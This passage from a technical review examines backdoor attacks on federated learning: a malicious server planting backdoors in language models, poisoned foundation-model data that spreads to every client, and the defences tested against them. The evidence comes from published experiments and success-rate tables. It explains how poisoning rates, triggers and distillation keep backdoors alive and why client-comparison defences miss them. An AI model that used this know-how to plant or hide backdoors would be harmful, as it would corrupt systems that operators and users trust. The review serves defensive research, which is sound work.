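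| Source of the server's training text | Attack success rate | Score for ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 7.69 |
| Generated from a hint about the subject | 93% | 4.67 |
| A public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The clients' own data | 95% | 7.47 |
| Text rebuilt from client updates | 95% | 7.41 |

Generated text planted the backdoor but made the model's ordinary answers worse, which would have exposed the attack. The public dataset planted the backdoor poorly and also harmed ordinary answers. The server could not use the clients' own data, but the client updates carry traces of the text they were trained on. Zhu and colleagues had the server extract words from these updates and had a language model write new examples around them. These examples worked almost as well as the real data. In further tests on two datasets, the server needed to analyse only 5% of the updates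 to reach success rates of 90% or more.

This attack may need realistic data because its task was harder. DABS inserted a ready-made detector for a visual pattern, while this attack had to change what a model writes without harming its style or accuracy. The evidence is also limited, since each test set contained only 100 questions and success was lower with another model, Qwen3-8B, at 75% to 85% on three of the four datasets when clients trained all its parameters.

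Secure aggregation did not stop the attack. The server still succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases when it saw only the sum of the updates, because it needed a rough idea of the clients' vocabulary rather than any one client's text. These tests had four or six clients, as in a small cross-silo system. A sum over thousands of phones might reveal less.

Other papers use the word backdoor differently. In *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026), a malicious server corrupts one adapter, a small trainable module attached to a frozen language model, and leaves the rest untouched. The paper calls this a privacy backdoor, but the attack is meant to recover a client's training text despite secure aggregation. It relies on the same access as DABS, because clients train whatever the server sends them.

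Defences against malicious clients still rely on the server not misusing its access. *FedSurrogate* (2026) assumes an uncompromised server. *Coward* (2025), which uses a watermark to detect clients that submit backdoored models, allows the server to make "arbitrary modifications to the global model".

### The objection that the result is trivial

A federated server can send clients any model it likes, including a backdoored one. One could therefore object that the 100% attack success rate of DABS shows only that the server controls the model. Zhu and colleagues partly accept this objection, noting that a malicious server often has simpler ways to influence answers, such as editing the model directly or changing the instructions that the finished system receives with each question.

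The objection is right about the success rate, which is unsurprising for an attacker with full control. But it assumes that the attacker owns the server and has unlimited time, and that nobody checks the model.

An intruder or a dishonest employee has to hide from the operator as well as the clients, and may lose access at any time. The results for the one-time replacement are more relevant to such an attacker than those for DABS itself, which needs access every ten rounds. The replacement succeeded at least 96% of the time, but with IID data it lowered clean accuracy by three to eight points, which an operator tracking that accuracy could have noticed. With non-IID data, the drop was about half a point or less, and accuracy already varied from round to round.

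Clients can also test the models they receive, although researchers often assume that they don't. In the data-stealing attack described by *No More Guessing* (2026), clients apply the server's parameters without verifying them. *MineGrad* (2026) notes that users implicitly trust the server's models and calls for formal mechanisms to guarantee their authenticity. If clients did check, a malicious server would have to send a backdoored model that passes their tests.

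Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that a server usually cannot hide data-stealing attacks from clients. Some of these attacks add a layer to the network, but common software either rejects or ignores parameters that do not fit the client's own architecture. Others set the image filters so that a picture passes through nearly unchanged, which a client can detect by inspecting the filters. SEER, the stealthiest attack they examined, learns its changes through training and leaves no such marks, but it depends on a type of layer that federated systems tend to avoid and on clients taking only one training step per round.

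Backdoors may be harder to catch this way. A server that steals data must make the clients' updates unusually revealing, whereas a backdoor can remain inactive during training. DABS also leaves the architecture unchanged, so the software would load its parameters without an error.

Zhu and colleagues tested two defenses that clients could use against a backdoor. In the first, clients kept earlier global models and measured how far each new one had moved. The poisoned final model had moved 2.4 to 2.9 times as far as the average honest one, enough to raise an alarm. But the attacker had not tried to keep the change small, and Zhu and colleagues expect that one who did could evade the check.

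In the second test, clients trained the final model a little further on their own data before using it. The attack success rate fell from 95% to 80% after 20 training steps, to 42% after 40 and to 8% after 100. Each step used five question-and-answer pairs. The watermark of Tekgul and colleagues lasted much longer, with at least 96% of it surviving 100 passes over one client's data on CIFAR-10. The type of trigger probably explains much of this difference. Ordinary medical conversations overlap with requests for a recommendation, so training on them can correct the model's response to such requests, but the watermark's trigger is patterned noise, which no client's photographs resemble. Local training is therefore a promising defence against only some backdoors.

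The objection does not apply when the server is honest and its operator has used a poisoned model or dataset without vetting it. The attacker has no control over training, so the backdoor has to survive without further help. The 15% that remained of the watermark planted only at the start suggests that this can be difficult, although that model began with random parameters and was trained in full. A pre-trained model that clients adjust only lightly might keep more of a backdoor. The attacker would also have a better chance if the server used the supplied model or data repeatedly during training, as some servers do with data from generative models.

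## 2023 to 2025: backdoors carried by generated data

Some federated servers train on synthetic data, which is produced by a generative model, and reuse the same examples in every round. Anyone who corrupts such a dataset once can therefore influence training many times. Between October 2023 and January 2024, Xi Li, Chen Wu, Jiaqi Wang and their co-authors released three papers on backdoors that spread this way. The server and all the clients are honest in these attacks, yet the attack success rate was above 90% in the last paper's main CIFAR-10 tests.

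### Why servers generate data

Clients with different architectures can learn from one another through ensemble distillation, but only if they have a shared set of examples. Li, Wu and Wang (2023), in *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, point out that results suffer badly when the shared examples differ from the clients' own data. Hospitals, for example, may find no public collection that resembles their patients' scans. A foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4, can produce labelled examples on request.

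Synthetic data can also shorten federated training. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, trained a model to predict the next word typed on Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. After pre-training on text that a language model had selected or written, it took about 600 rounds of federated training to reach 17% accuracy among US users, compared with about 1,100 rounds after pre-training on ordinary web text.

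The server can train a small generator instead of using a foundation model. *Towards One-shot Federated Learning* (2025) surveys systems in which clients send their models only once. In these systems, the generator learns to turn random noise into examples that the client models classify confidently, and the server uses these examples for distillation. Other methods let clients steer the generator. In *POPri* (2025), private feedback from clients guides a language model towards text like theirs. In *Scaling Synthetic-Image Pre-Training for Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Vision Models* (2026), devices upload compressed summaries of their pictures so that the server's image generator can imitate their style. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a synthetic image set that can train any architecture, so the operator doesn't have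 to produce a new set for each one.

### The training cycle and its loss

Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, studied a system that uses synthetic data both to train the starting model and to combine what clients have learned. They revised the paper in April 2025, and the results given here are from that revision. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The server asks a foundation model for labelled examples that resemble the clients' data. It trains a starting model on them, or one for each architecture if the clients use several.
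2. Clients download the starting model, train it on their private data and send back the parameters.
3. The server averages the parameters of clients that share an architecture.
4. The server improves each averaged model by ensemble distillation. The averaged model is the student, the clients' models are the teachers, and the examples are the synthetic ones from step 1.
5. Clients download the result, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

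In step 4, the server adjusts the student G to reduce the average of this loss over all synthetic examples x and their labels y:

L = α · CE(G(x), y) + (1 − α) · τ² · KL(σ(G(x)/τ), σ(ḡ(x)/τ))

- G(x) is the student's list of raw scores for the classes, and ḡ(x) is the average of the client models' scores.
- σ, the softmax function, turns scores into probabilities that add up to one.
- CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the student gives a high probability to the label y.
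- KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the clients'. It is zero when they match.
- τ, the temperature, makes the probabilities more even when it is above 1. The factor τ² compensates for the smaller gradients that this produces.
- α sets the balance between learning from the labels and learning from the clients.

Li and colleagues set τ to 1 and α to 0.2, so the clients' opinion counts four times as much as the label. If the server computes the divergence in the usual direction, from teacher to student, the loss for one example is smallest when the student gives the label a probability of

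α + (1 − α) · q

where q is the probability that the averaged client scores give it. If the clients are 90% sure of the label, the student moves towards 92%. If they give it only 10%, the student moves towards 28%. A correct label thus helps the student when the clients are wrong. A false label does the opposite, and the server applies it again in every round.

### One corruption, inherited by every client

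The attacker in the 2024 paper can tamper with the requests that the server sends to the foundation model, so that some of the generated examples contain a trigger and have the label of the attacker's chosen class. The attacker acts only once and cannot see the clients' data or take part in federated training.

The server trains its starting model on these examples, so the model learns the backdoor before any client has joined. Every client then downloads the model and trains it on clean private data. This weakens the backdoor, but the clients' models still tend to give the attacker's answer on triggered examples. When the server uses those models as teachers, the student learns their shared mistake, and the false labels reinforce it.

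No client sends a poisoned update, so defences that search for outliers detect little. Li and colleagues tried seven existing defences, which left the backdoor largely in place.

### From initial training to distillation

The research began with *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2023), which tested a simpler system that used synthetic data only to train the starting model. The researchers then ran 50 rounds of ordinary federated averaging with 100 clients, 15 of which took part in each round. On AG News, a collection of news stories in four subjects, the final attack success rate was 94% with IID data and 96% with non-IID data. On the CIFAR-10 images, it was 74% and 79%. The researchers attributed the lower image results to their choice of backdoor, which affected only one class of image, whereas the text backdoor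 affected every class except the target.

Another test used sentences from film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative. The attack success rate was above 99%. However, models without a backdoor also gave the attacker's answer for 11% to 42% of the sentences containing the trigger, so part of that rate was due to ordinary error.

In November 2023, Li and colleagues turned to clients with different architectures. The server sends the clients the synthetic dataset, and each client trains on it before training on its own data. The clients then repeatedly compare their outputs on the shared examples and train towards the average. This distillation uses no labels, so the clients' matching outputs on triggered examples sustain the backdoor.

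The results were less consistent. With non-IID data, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 84% in a cross-device test and 87% in a cross-silo test, although clean accuracy fell by about five points in both. On AG News, attack success was 72% with 50 clients but 20% with five. A malicious client achieved 42% in the five-client test. Clients also receive the synthetic examples and can inspect them, which makes the attack riskier for the attacker than in the 2024 system, where the examples stay on the server.

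### The main experiment

For the 2024 paper, Li and colleagues generated 10,000 examples each for CIFAR-10, AG News and CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes. They used GPT-4 for text and the image generator DALL-E for pictures. They poisoned 20% of the examples in every class except the target class and ran 50 rounds of training.

The cross-device test on CIFAR-10 had 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and the cross-silo test had ten clients, all of which took part in every round. The researchers used fewer clients for CIFAR-100 so that each would have enough data. They compared the attack with one by a malicious client that poisoned its own data and enlarged its updates. The table gives results for clients that all used the ResNet-18 architecture.

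| Test | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, poisoned synthetic data | Attack success, malicious client | Attack success, poisoned synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-device, CIFAR-10, IID | 66.28% | 63.92% | 3.96% | 96.36% |
| Cross-device, CIFAR-10, non-IID | 89.03% | 88.14% | 8.08% | 93.54% |
| Cross-device, CIFAR-100, IID | 31.02% | 30.40% | 7.28% | 89.58% |
| Cross-device, CIFAR-100, non-IID | 61.82% | 60.28% | 2.65% | 81.64% |
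| Cross-silo, CIFAR-10, IID | 81.60% | 81.66% | 40.58% | 93.83% |
| Cross-silo, CIFAR-10, non-IID | 94.23% | 94.38% | 29.44% | 92.13% |
| Cross-silo, CIFAR-100, IID | 43.04% | 43.32% | 63.87% | 87.31% |
| Cross-silo, CIFAR-100, non-IID | 61.24% | 60.92% | 19.60% | 83.37% |

Clean accuracy is higher with non-IID data because the researchers tested each client's model on pictures distributed like that client's own. A client with mostly pictures of cats and ships has an easier test than one with pictures from all ten classes.

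Poisoned synthetic data worked about equally well in large and small systems, since every client started with the backdoor. The malicious client's success depended on how often it took part. In the first row, its success rate was 3.96%, hardly different from the 3.87% the researchers measured with no attack. Giving clients different architectures changed little, and poisoned synthetic data still succeeded at least 85% of the time. On AG News, which they tested only in the cross-silo setting, success was lower, at 71% to 79%.

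The comparison probably makes client attacks look weaker than they are. Li and colleagues enlarged the malicious client's updates by 300%, which could mean three or four times their original size. Full model replacement would need a factor of ten here. It worked almost every time for Bagdasaryan and colleagues, although their server did no distillation that might have weakened the backdoor.

The November 2023 comparison has a different problem. Li and colleagues added triggered examples with correct labels to the shared dataset, intending to help the malicious client's misbehaviour pass to other clients during distillation. But all clients first trained on that dataset, and training on correctly labelled triggered examples teaches a model to ignore the trigger. In one test on film reviews, the client attack succeeded 0.01% of the time, compared with 4.28% when there was no attack. The problems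 with these comparisons affect the measured advantage of poisoned synthetic data over client attacks, but not its own high success rates.

### Why the backdoor lasts

In a cross-silo test on CIFAR-10 with IID data, Li and colleagues compared the effects of poisoning the synthetic data used for initial training, for distillation, or for both. When both were poisoned, attack success stayed above 80% throughout. When only the initial training data was poisoned, the backdoor worked at first, but its success rate fell to about 10% by the end. When only the distillation data was poisoned, the success rate climbed slowly and took about 40 rounds to reach 80%.

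A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let p be the probability that a model gives the attacker's class on a triggered picture, and suppose that honest training on clients' data removes a tenth of it each round. Suppose also that the server distils the student until it reaches the lowest loss. With α at 0.2 and poisoned labels, the next value is

p_next = 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.9 · p

A model that starts clean rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.34 and 0.45, and approaches 0.71. A model that starts at 0.95 falls towards the same value. If the distillation data contains no triggered pictures, nothing replaces what honest training removes, and 0.95 falls to about 0.33 after ten rounds and 0.12 after twenty. The attacker therefore gets early success from the starting poison, but needs poison in the distillation data to keep the backdoor in place.

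The calculation is too simple, because it implies that a larger α, which gives more weight to the false labels, should strengthen the backdoor. In the experiment, raising α above 0.6 lowered attack success from 85% to 65%. Li and colleagues do not explain this. The teachers' agreement may sustain an existing backdoor better than the labels do, as that agreement had to sustain the backdoor in the November 2023 system. Changing the temperature had little effect, and attack success stayed at or above 80% even when clients did two and a half times as many training passes as the server did distillation passes.

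The fall to 10% also seems to conflict with the October 2023 results, where a backdoor planted only in initial training still worked on at least 74% of triggered pictures after 50 rounds. The amount of honest training may account for much of the difference. In each round of the earlier test, 15 clients each made three passes over their own hundredth of the data, equivalent to 0.45 passes over the whole dataset. In the later test, ten clients each made five passes over their own tenth, equivalent to five passes over the whole dataset, or about eleven times as much training. The later server also distilled on clean synthetic examples between rounds. Because the tests used different triggers too, they don't show how quickly a backdoor of this kind normally fades. The watermark that Tekgul and colleagues planted only in the starting model faded nearly as much as the later test's backdoor.

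### How much poison the attack needs

At a poisoning rate of 20%, a CIFAR-10 set of 10,000 pictures with equal classes contains 1,800 poisoned ones. Li and colleagues also tested rates from 1% to 15% and found that attack success exceeded 80% at rates above 10%. In their November 2023 tests, which used five clients with different architectures, they had reached about 75% at a rate of 5%. The poisoning rate the attack needs therefore depends on the system, but neither paper shows it working well with only a few poisoned examples.

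Amounts this large are easy to notice. A small trigger may escape a quick look, but most poisoned pictures have the wrong label. If the attacker's examples were evenly divided among ten classes before they were all given the target's label, an operator who checked 20 pictures at random and recognised every wrong label would have about a 2% chance of finding none at the 20% rate, 15% at the 10% rate and 40% at the 5% rate. Counting labels might be enough, because at the 20% rate the target's label would appear on 2,800 of the 10,000 pictures and each of the others on only 800.

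This does not help an operator who never looks at the data. Image generators also make mistakes without any attack, so a reviewer could dismiss some wrong labels as noise. A careful attacker might spread false labels over several classes or choose a rarer trigger, but these papers did not test either.

### Who could corrupt the generator

The two 2023 papers assume that the server downloads a publicly available language model that an attacker has already compromised with hidden instructions. But such instructions are part of the software around a model, not its parameters. The 2024 paper assumes that the server uses a commercial model over the internet and that an attacker can alter the server's requests. In all three papers, the researchers obtained their data by giving such instructions to GPT-4 themselves.

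Li and colleagues call the attacker external because it needs no access to federated training, but it does need access to the server's requests to the foundation model, which is already considerable. A company that relays the requests, a dishonest employee, or whoever maintains the software that writes them would have this access. Some of these people could probably interfere with the server more directly, so the attack would suit someone who could reach only the data-generation step, and only for a short time.

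A more distant attacker might poison the generator's own training data, for example by publishing text that the generator's developer later collects. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested whether such poison appears in a language model's output. They poisoned 2% of the examples used to train an eight-billion-parameter model, then gave the model ordinary queries and counted how many of its answers contained the attacker's content.

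Liang and colleagues tried five existing backdoor methods with three kinds of misbehaviour. The backdoor usually worked more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present, but poisoned content appeared in at most 0.45% of the generated examples, because ordinary queries seldom touch on the trigger or the poisoned subject. In collections holding more than 4.3 million queries, at most 0.24% of the queries in any collection related to the poisoned subjects they examined. They argue that adding more poison would not help, because the attacker does not choose the queries.

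This is the control that Li, Wu and Wang give their attacker. Without it, an ordinary poisoned generator would produce less than a twentieth of the poison that the 2024 attack needed to succeed reliably. But Liang and colleagues also designed an attack to make poisoned content spread into unrelated answers, and it raised the poisoned share in the backdoor tests to between 22% and 79%. Some versions made the original model's backdoor less reliable, although combining old and new methods largely avoided this.

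Those percentages are not directly comparable with a poisoning rate in federated learning, because a piece of the attacker's text inside a long answer is different from a labelled example with a trigger and the wrong class. Liang and colleagues tested only language models and did not use federated training, so the full path from poisoned web text to a backdoor on a client's device remains untested in these papers.

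### Generated data in deployed systems

Li, Wu and Wang used small benchmarks, which don't show how the attack would work in a real product. Gboard is the clearest example of a deployed system that uses generated data. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that Google now uses federated learning and differential privacy to train all Gboard language models that learn from user data, and that it uses synthetic data to improve pre-training.

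Wu and colleagues describe how this worked for a small next-word model with about six million parameters. Google's PaLM 2-S language model selected web text on subjects people might discuss on their phones, rewrote some of it as conversations and wrote other conversations from scratch. Before training on user data, the small model trained on this text predicted 14.5% of US users' next words correctly, compared with 11.8% for one trained on unfiltered web text. Google then trained it further on phones drawn from populations of about 13 million devices in the US and 8 million in India. In live tests, the finished US model reduced the share of words users corrected by 0.64% compared with the older approach.

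*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes a related method for creating synthetic data that reflects broad trends in what users write, without collecting their emails or texts. Apple uses the method to learn about those trends, but the description is not evidence that it uses synthetic data to train a federated model.

Gboard differs from the experimental target in several ways. Google generated the data with its own model, so there would be no requests to another company for an outsider to intercept. Xu and Zhang also note that developers can inspect synthetic data before training on it, and that Google screens it for personal information. Neither check is designed to find backdoors. Xu and Zhang describe the federated system itself as having "a trusted server".

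Of the 166 gigabytes in the combined dataset, 136 were existing web pages that the language model had selected rather than text it had generated. Someone who planted poisoned text on the web might therefore get it into the dataset without having to make a generator reproduce it. The model selected pages by whether their subject was likely to come up on a phone, which would not necessarily exclude poisoned pages. An attacker would still need to get enough text into a very large collection, and most could not achieve the 20% rate used in the experiments.

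Google's papers describe using synthetic data to train the starting model, not for distillation in every round. A backdoor in Gboard's starting model would therefore be like the one that faded to about 10%, except that phones train Gboard's model for many hundreds of rounds instead of 50. A rare trigger sentence could slow the fading, as could differential privacy's limit on the size of each phone's update. Neither Google's papers nor those by Li, Wu and Wang measure how long such a backdoor would last under these conditions.

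## Testing client-focused defences against poisoned generated data

All three papers on poisoned synthetic data argue that existing defences would miss the backdoor because honest clients send honest updates. In October 2023, Li and colleagues called their attack "invisible to existing federated backdoor defenses", although they had not tested any defence against it. In their November 2023 paper, Li and colleagues again wrote that the attack evades existing defences, but elsewhere they said only that it could help evade them. They argued that no abnormal update would appear when the server combined the clients' parameters. But clients in that system share only their outputs on the synthetic examples, so Krum and similar rules would have no parameters to compare.

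The 2024 paper tested the claim with seven defences. None stopped the attack, though some weakened it more than the paper's text suggests.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues tested the defences on the system in which the server uses the same poisoned examples to train the starting model and to distil the clients' knowledge in every round. They aimed to tune each defence so that clean accuracy fell by no more than 10%, except for pruning, where they fixed the share of neurons removed at 20%. The table gives the results for ten clients with IID data, with every client taking part in every round. Clean accuracy without a defence was 81.66%.

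| Defence | What the server does | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Averages the clients' models | – | 93.83% |
| Norm limit | Shortens long updates | 3.14 | 72.42% |
| Norm limit with noise | Shortens long updates and adds random noise | 15.28 | 80.24% |
| Krum | Uses the one update that is closest to its neighbours | 1.72 | 93.36% |
| ClipCluster | Shortens long updates, groups them by direction and keeps the largest group | 0.50 | 92.83% |
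| SignGuard | Rejects updates with an unusual length or an unusual mix of increases and decreases | 0.21 | 92.77% |
| RFOUT | Filters out outlying values for each parameter separately | 0.02 | 92.84% |
| Pruning | After training, removes neurons that clean data seldom activates | 0.56 | 84.79% |

### Filters without an outlier to find

Krum, ClipCluster, SignGuard and RFOUT all compare clients with one another, but in this attack all the clients share the backdoor. Krum picks a single client's model, and any model it picks contains the backdoor. The server then distils the result on the poisoned examples, which strengthens the backdoor again.

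Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100, non-IID data, larger cross-device systems and clients with different architectures, for a total of 16 image tests. With ClipCluster, SignGuard or RFOUT, the attack success rate was about 80% or higher in every test but one, where the reported rate with RFOUT was 64.77%. That figure is probably a misprint for 84.77%, since the rate with SignGuard in the same test was 84.76%.

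These three filters often gave almost identical results. On IID CIFAR-100 data with five clients, for example, the attack success rates against them were 89.00%, 88.99% and 88.98%, and none lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.12 points. Filters that accepted nearly every update would be expected to give results like these.

If so, they should also have matched plain averaging, but they did not always. In the cross-device test on non-IID CIFAR-100 data, the attack succeeded 81.64% of the time without a defence but about 89% of the time with each of the three filters. The difference may be due to chance, since the paper gives one figure per test and does not report how much results varied between runs. It is also possible that the filters rejected some clients whose training had removed more of the backdoor than usual, because such clients are outliers when most others have the backdoor.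 Either way, a drop of a few points in another test is weak evidence that a filter helped.

Krum was the only one of the four defences that lowered attack success by more than a few points in several tests, but it also sharply reduced clean accuracy. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data with ten clients, attack success fell from 92.13% to 83.70%, while clean accuracy fell by 44 points, to about 50%. The server was using one client's model instead of an average, and with non-IID data that client had probably trained mostly on a few of the ten classes.

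### Norm limits and noise

The other defences had more effect. This table covers further cross-silo tests in which all clients used the same architecture. Each entry gives the attack success rate, then the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. AG News is the text dataset.

| Test | No defence | Norm limit | Norm limit with noise | Krum | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 92.13% | 71.13%; 0.74 | 69.27%; 18.45 | 83.70%; 44.44 | 62.98%; 0.67 |
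| CIFAR-100, IID | 87.31% | 70.13%; 3.46 | 67.18%; 15.90 | 87.09%; 1.14 | 77.84%; 1.22 |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 83.37% | 45.51%; 3.75 | 43.74%; 3.99 | 79.17%; 12.74 | 64.85%; 1.89 |
| AG News, IID | 76.07% | 71.34%; 2.13 | 40.25%; 11.50 | 75.21%; 1.11 | 37.81%; 0.31 |
| AG News, non-IID | 71.00% | 66.83%; 0.78 | 38.76%; 8.97 | 69.87%; 0.45 | 65.66%; 1.06 |

In Li and colleagues' cross-device tests on CIFAR-10, a norm limit lowered attack success only from 96.36% to 95.53% with IID data. In their cross-silo tests, the limit alone lowered it by 21 points with both IID and non-IID data. Their statement that attack success stayed close to the undefended rate under a norm limit, with or without noise, is true of the cross-device tests but not the cross-silo tests.

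The largest effect on images was with non-IID CIFAR-100 data, where attack success fell to about 45% and clean accuracy fell by about four points. The backdoor still worked, since without an attack the model gave the attacker's class for only 0.41% of the triggered pictures in this test.

Li and colleagues explain that these defences did not work better because training on clean data produces few unusually long updates for the server to shorten, and because distillation strengthens the backdoor after the server has combined the updates. They do not explain why a norm limit worked as well as it did. Honest updates gradually weaken the backdoor, so shortening them might be expected to preserve it. The limit may have changed how the averaged model responded to distillation, but the paper does not test this or report the limits used.

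Adding noise to the norm-limited updates did little to reduce attack success on images. In the 16 image tests, attack success with noise was at most five points lower than with the limit alone, and in two tests it was eight to ten points higher. Noise helped more on text. Attack success across the four AG News tests, two of which used mixed architectures, averaged 76% without a defence, 73% with a norm limit and 43% with both the limit and noise. But the noise affected every parameter, including those needed for ordinary classification, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 13 points.

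That loss exceeds the 10% maximum that Li and colleagues set. Noise lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points in 10 of its 20 tests and Krum in 6 of 20, while ClipCluster did so twice and the norm limit once. An operator who kept to the maximum would therefore have had to give up some of the best results for noise, but not the 43.74% on non-IID CIFAR-100 data or the 38.76% on non-IID AG News.

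### Pruning the finished model

Pruning is the only one of the seven defences that takes place after training. The clients run the finished model on their own clean data, and the server removes neurons that this data hardly activates. The method assumes that a backdoor relies on neurons that respond mainly to the trigger, like those Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign detector.

Li and colleagues attribute pruning's success to this timing. By then the server has stopped distilling on poisoned examples, so nothing rebuilds what pruning removes. Even with pruning, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time in every image test. Pruning leaves in place the neurons that ordinary pictures activate, and much of the backdoor may have depended on those neurons.

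Another possible reason is that the server pruned too little. Pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 2.9 points, so Li and colleagues could have removed more neurons and stayed within their 10% limit on accuracy loss. They tuned the other defences but tested only one pruning rate, so the results may understate how well pruning can work.

The paper calls pruning the most effective defence. Pruning gave the lowest attack success rate in seven of the eight CIFAR-10 tests, but a norm limit with or without noise did better in all eight CIFAR-100 tests, and noise did better in three of the four AG News tests. The case for pruning is stronger when accuracy is also considered, since on AG News it reduced accuracy by an average of about one point, compared with 13 for noise.

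One of the pruning results is also doubtful. For IID CIFAR-10 data, the paper gives the same loss (0.56 points) and attack success rate (84.79%) for the cross-silo and cross-device tests. One pair is probably a copying error. With mixed architectures, the attack success rates were 72.55% in the cross-silo test and 87.19% in the cross-device test. If the cross-silo figure is wrong, pruning may have worked better there than the first table suggests.

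### What the seven tests leave open

Li and colleagues did not report how the same defences, at the same settings, performed against a malicious client. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a poor result is due to the new attack and how much to the defence's settings. They also tested the defences one at a time. An operator could combine a norm limit during training with pruning afterwards, which might remove more of the backdoor than either does alone.

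A larger gap is that all seven defences were designed to counter malicious clients. None checked the synthetic examples for wrong labels, searched the starting model for a backdoor before clients received it, or distilled on examples from a second source. Distilling on clean examples could work well, since it cut attack success to about 10% in the researchers' comparison of poisoned stages, lower than with any of the seven defences. An operator would need to have clean examples and know that they were clean.

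The experiments are therefore good evidence that comparing clients does not detect this attack, but much weaker evidence that the attack is hard to stop.

### FoundationFL: copies of a client's update

Some defences give the server its own reference for judging clients. FLTrust used a small dataset that employees collected by hand, but an operator may not know what the clients' data looks like, or may have no right to hold any. Two recent defences instead have the server produce the reference.

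Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues introduced the first, FoundationFL, in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025). Despite its name, it does not use a foundation model. The server adds what the paper calls synthetic updates to those it receives, but these are copies of one client's update. In each round, the server does the following:

1. For each parameter, it finds the largest and the smallest value that any client sent. Together these values form two extreme updates, u_max and u_min.
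2. It gives each client's update uₖ a score, which is the distance to the nearer of the two extremes: sₖ = min(‖uₖ − u_max‖, ‖uₖ − u_min‖).
3. It copies the update with the highest score. By default, it makes half as many copies as there are clients.
4. It takes the median or trimmed mean of the clients' updates and the copies together.

Suppose four clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 10 for a single parameter. The extremes are 0.9 and 10, so the scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0. The server adds two copies of 1.1, and the median of all six values is 1.1. The copies make the set less scattered, which makes it harder for a malicious client to hide among honest clients with non-IID data.

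In a CIFAR-10 test, 20 of 100 clients sent enlarged, backdoored updates. The attack succeeded 96% of the time against the ordinary median and 2% against the median with copies. Clean accuracy was 76% with the copies and 72% without them. On handwritten digits, the method still worked well when 45% of clients were malicious, but errors rose sharply under one attack at 50%.

Two further tests show how much the reference depends on the clients. In the first, the server used only the copied update. The backdoor then succeeded every time on handwritten digits, apparently because the server could copy a malicious client's update. In the second, the server added random updates with the same average and spread as those it had received. The attack again succeeded every time, on both the digits and CIFAR-10, presumably because the malicious clients' huge values had distorted the average and spread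 used to generate the random updates.

Fang and colleagues assume that most clients are honest and that the server is secure. Their mathematical guarantee also assumes that the server produces the synthetic updates from a clean dataset distributed like the clients' data. They say they make this assumption only for the proof, so the proof covers a different procedure from the one they tested.

All 12 attacks in the experiments came from clients, and none involved a poisoned starting model or dataset. There is little reason to expect the method to help in those cases, because a backdoor already in the model the clients received cancels out of their updates, as it does for the older defences. The server would choose an honest client's update to copy, and the backdoor would remain in the model.

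### SD-CSFL: testing clients on generated pictures

The second defence does rely on a generative model. Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues describe it in *SD-CSFL* (2026). The server runs every client's model on a set of generated pictures, called the calibration set, and measures how uncertain the model's answers are. The measure is entropy:

H(x) = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the model gives to class c for picture x, and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of about 0.33, while 0.5 and 0.5 give the maximum of about 0.69. A client's score is the average entropy over the calibration set.

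Alharbi and colleagues argue that when a client trains its model both to classify correctly and to respond to a trigger, the model's predictions on ordinary pictures become less certain. The server ranks the clients by score, keeps those between the 30th and 70th percentiles, and averages their models. Rejected clients do not receive the next global model or, in one version, receive a copy with a little noise added.

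The researchers tested the method with 30 clients, of which 20%, 40% or 60% were malicious. They used CIFAR-10 and images of 525 bird species, and reported low success rates for three kinds of backdoor attack designed to evade defences.

Some of their detection figures are hard to reconcile with the rule they describe. A server that keeps only the middle 40% of scores rejects 60% of clients in every round, even if all of them are honest. When 40% of clients were malicious, they report that the server rejected all of the malicious clients and 17% of the honest ones, but the rule would have required it to reject a third of the honest ones. And if the malicious clients all had higher scores than the honest clients, the upper cut-off would remove only the top 30% of clients and miss a quarter of the malicious ones. The experiments may therefore have used a different procedure from the published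 one.

Alharbi and colleagues' calibration set for CIFAR-10 contains 14,523 pictures. They used ChatGPT to refine written descriptions and the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn these into pictures in exaggerated artistic styles, which they expected to make malicious models respond more erratically. They describe the set as clean and trusted, and add that because the server needs no client data, there is less risk of someone poisoning the data used for checking.

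This removes the clients as a source of poison, but not the generator. Li and colleagues also used a language model to write descriptions for an image generator when they produced their poisoned pictures in 2023. An attacker who could alter the server's requests in one system might be able to do so in the other.

The damage would depend on what else the attacker controlled. In SD-CSFL, the server does not train on the calibration pictures, so poisoning them would not plant a backdoor by itself, but it could affect which clients the server rejects. A backdoored model is usually very confident on pictures that contain its trigger, so including such pictures in the calibration set would lower a malicious client's score and might bring it into the accepted range. False labels would matter less, because the server uses the labels only to balance the classes.

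If the same corrupted generator also supplied the data for the starting model, every client would begin with the backdoor, and their scores would shift together. Because the server recalculates the percentiles from these scores in each round, the percentiles would shift too, and the server would still accept the middle 40%.

The main experiments do not include a poisoned calibration set, but the closest tests changed the set's quality in other ways. Real CIFAR-10 pictures gave slightly better accuracy than generated ones, and a set with unequal numbers of pictures per class led to lower accuracy and more successful attacks. The defence is therefore sensitive to the contents of the calibration set even when nobody has tampered with it.

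## 2024 and 2025: stronger attacks on split learning

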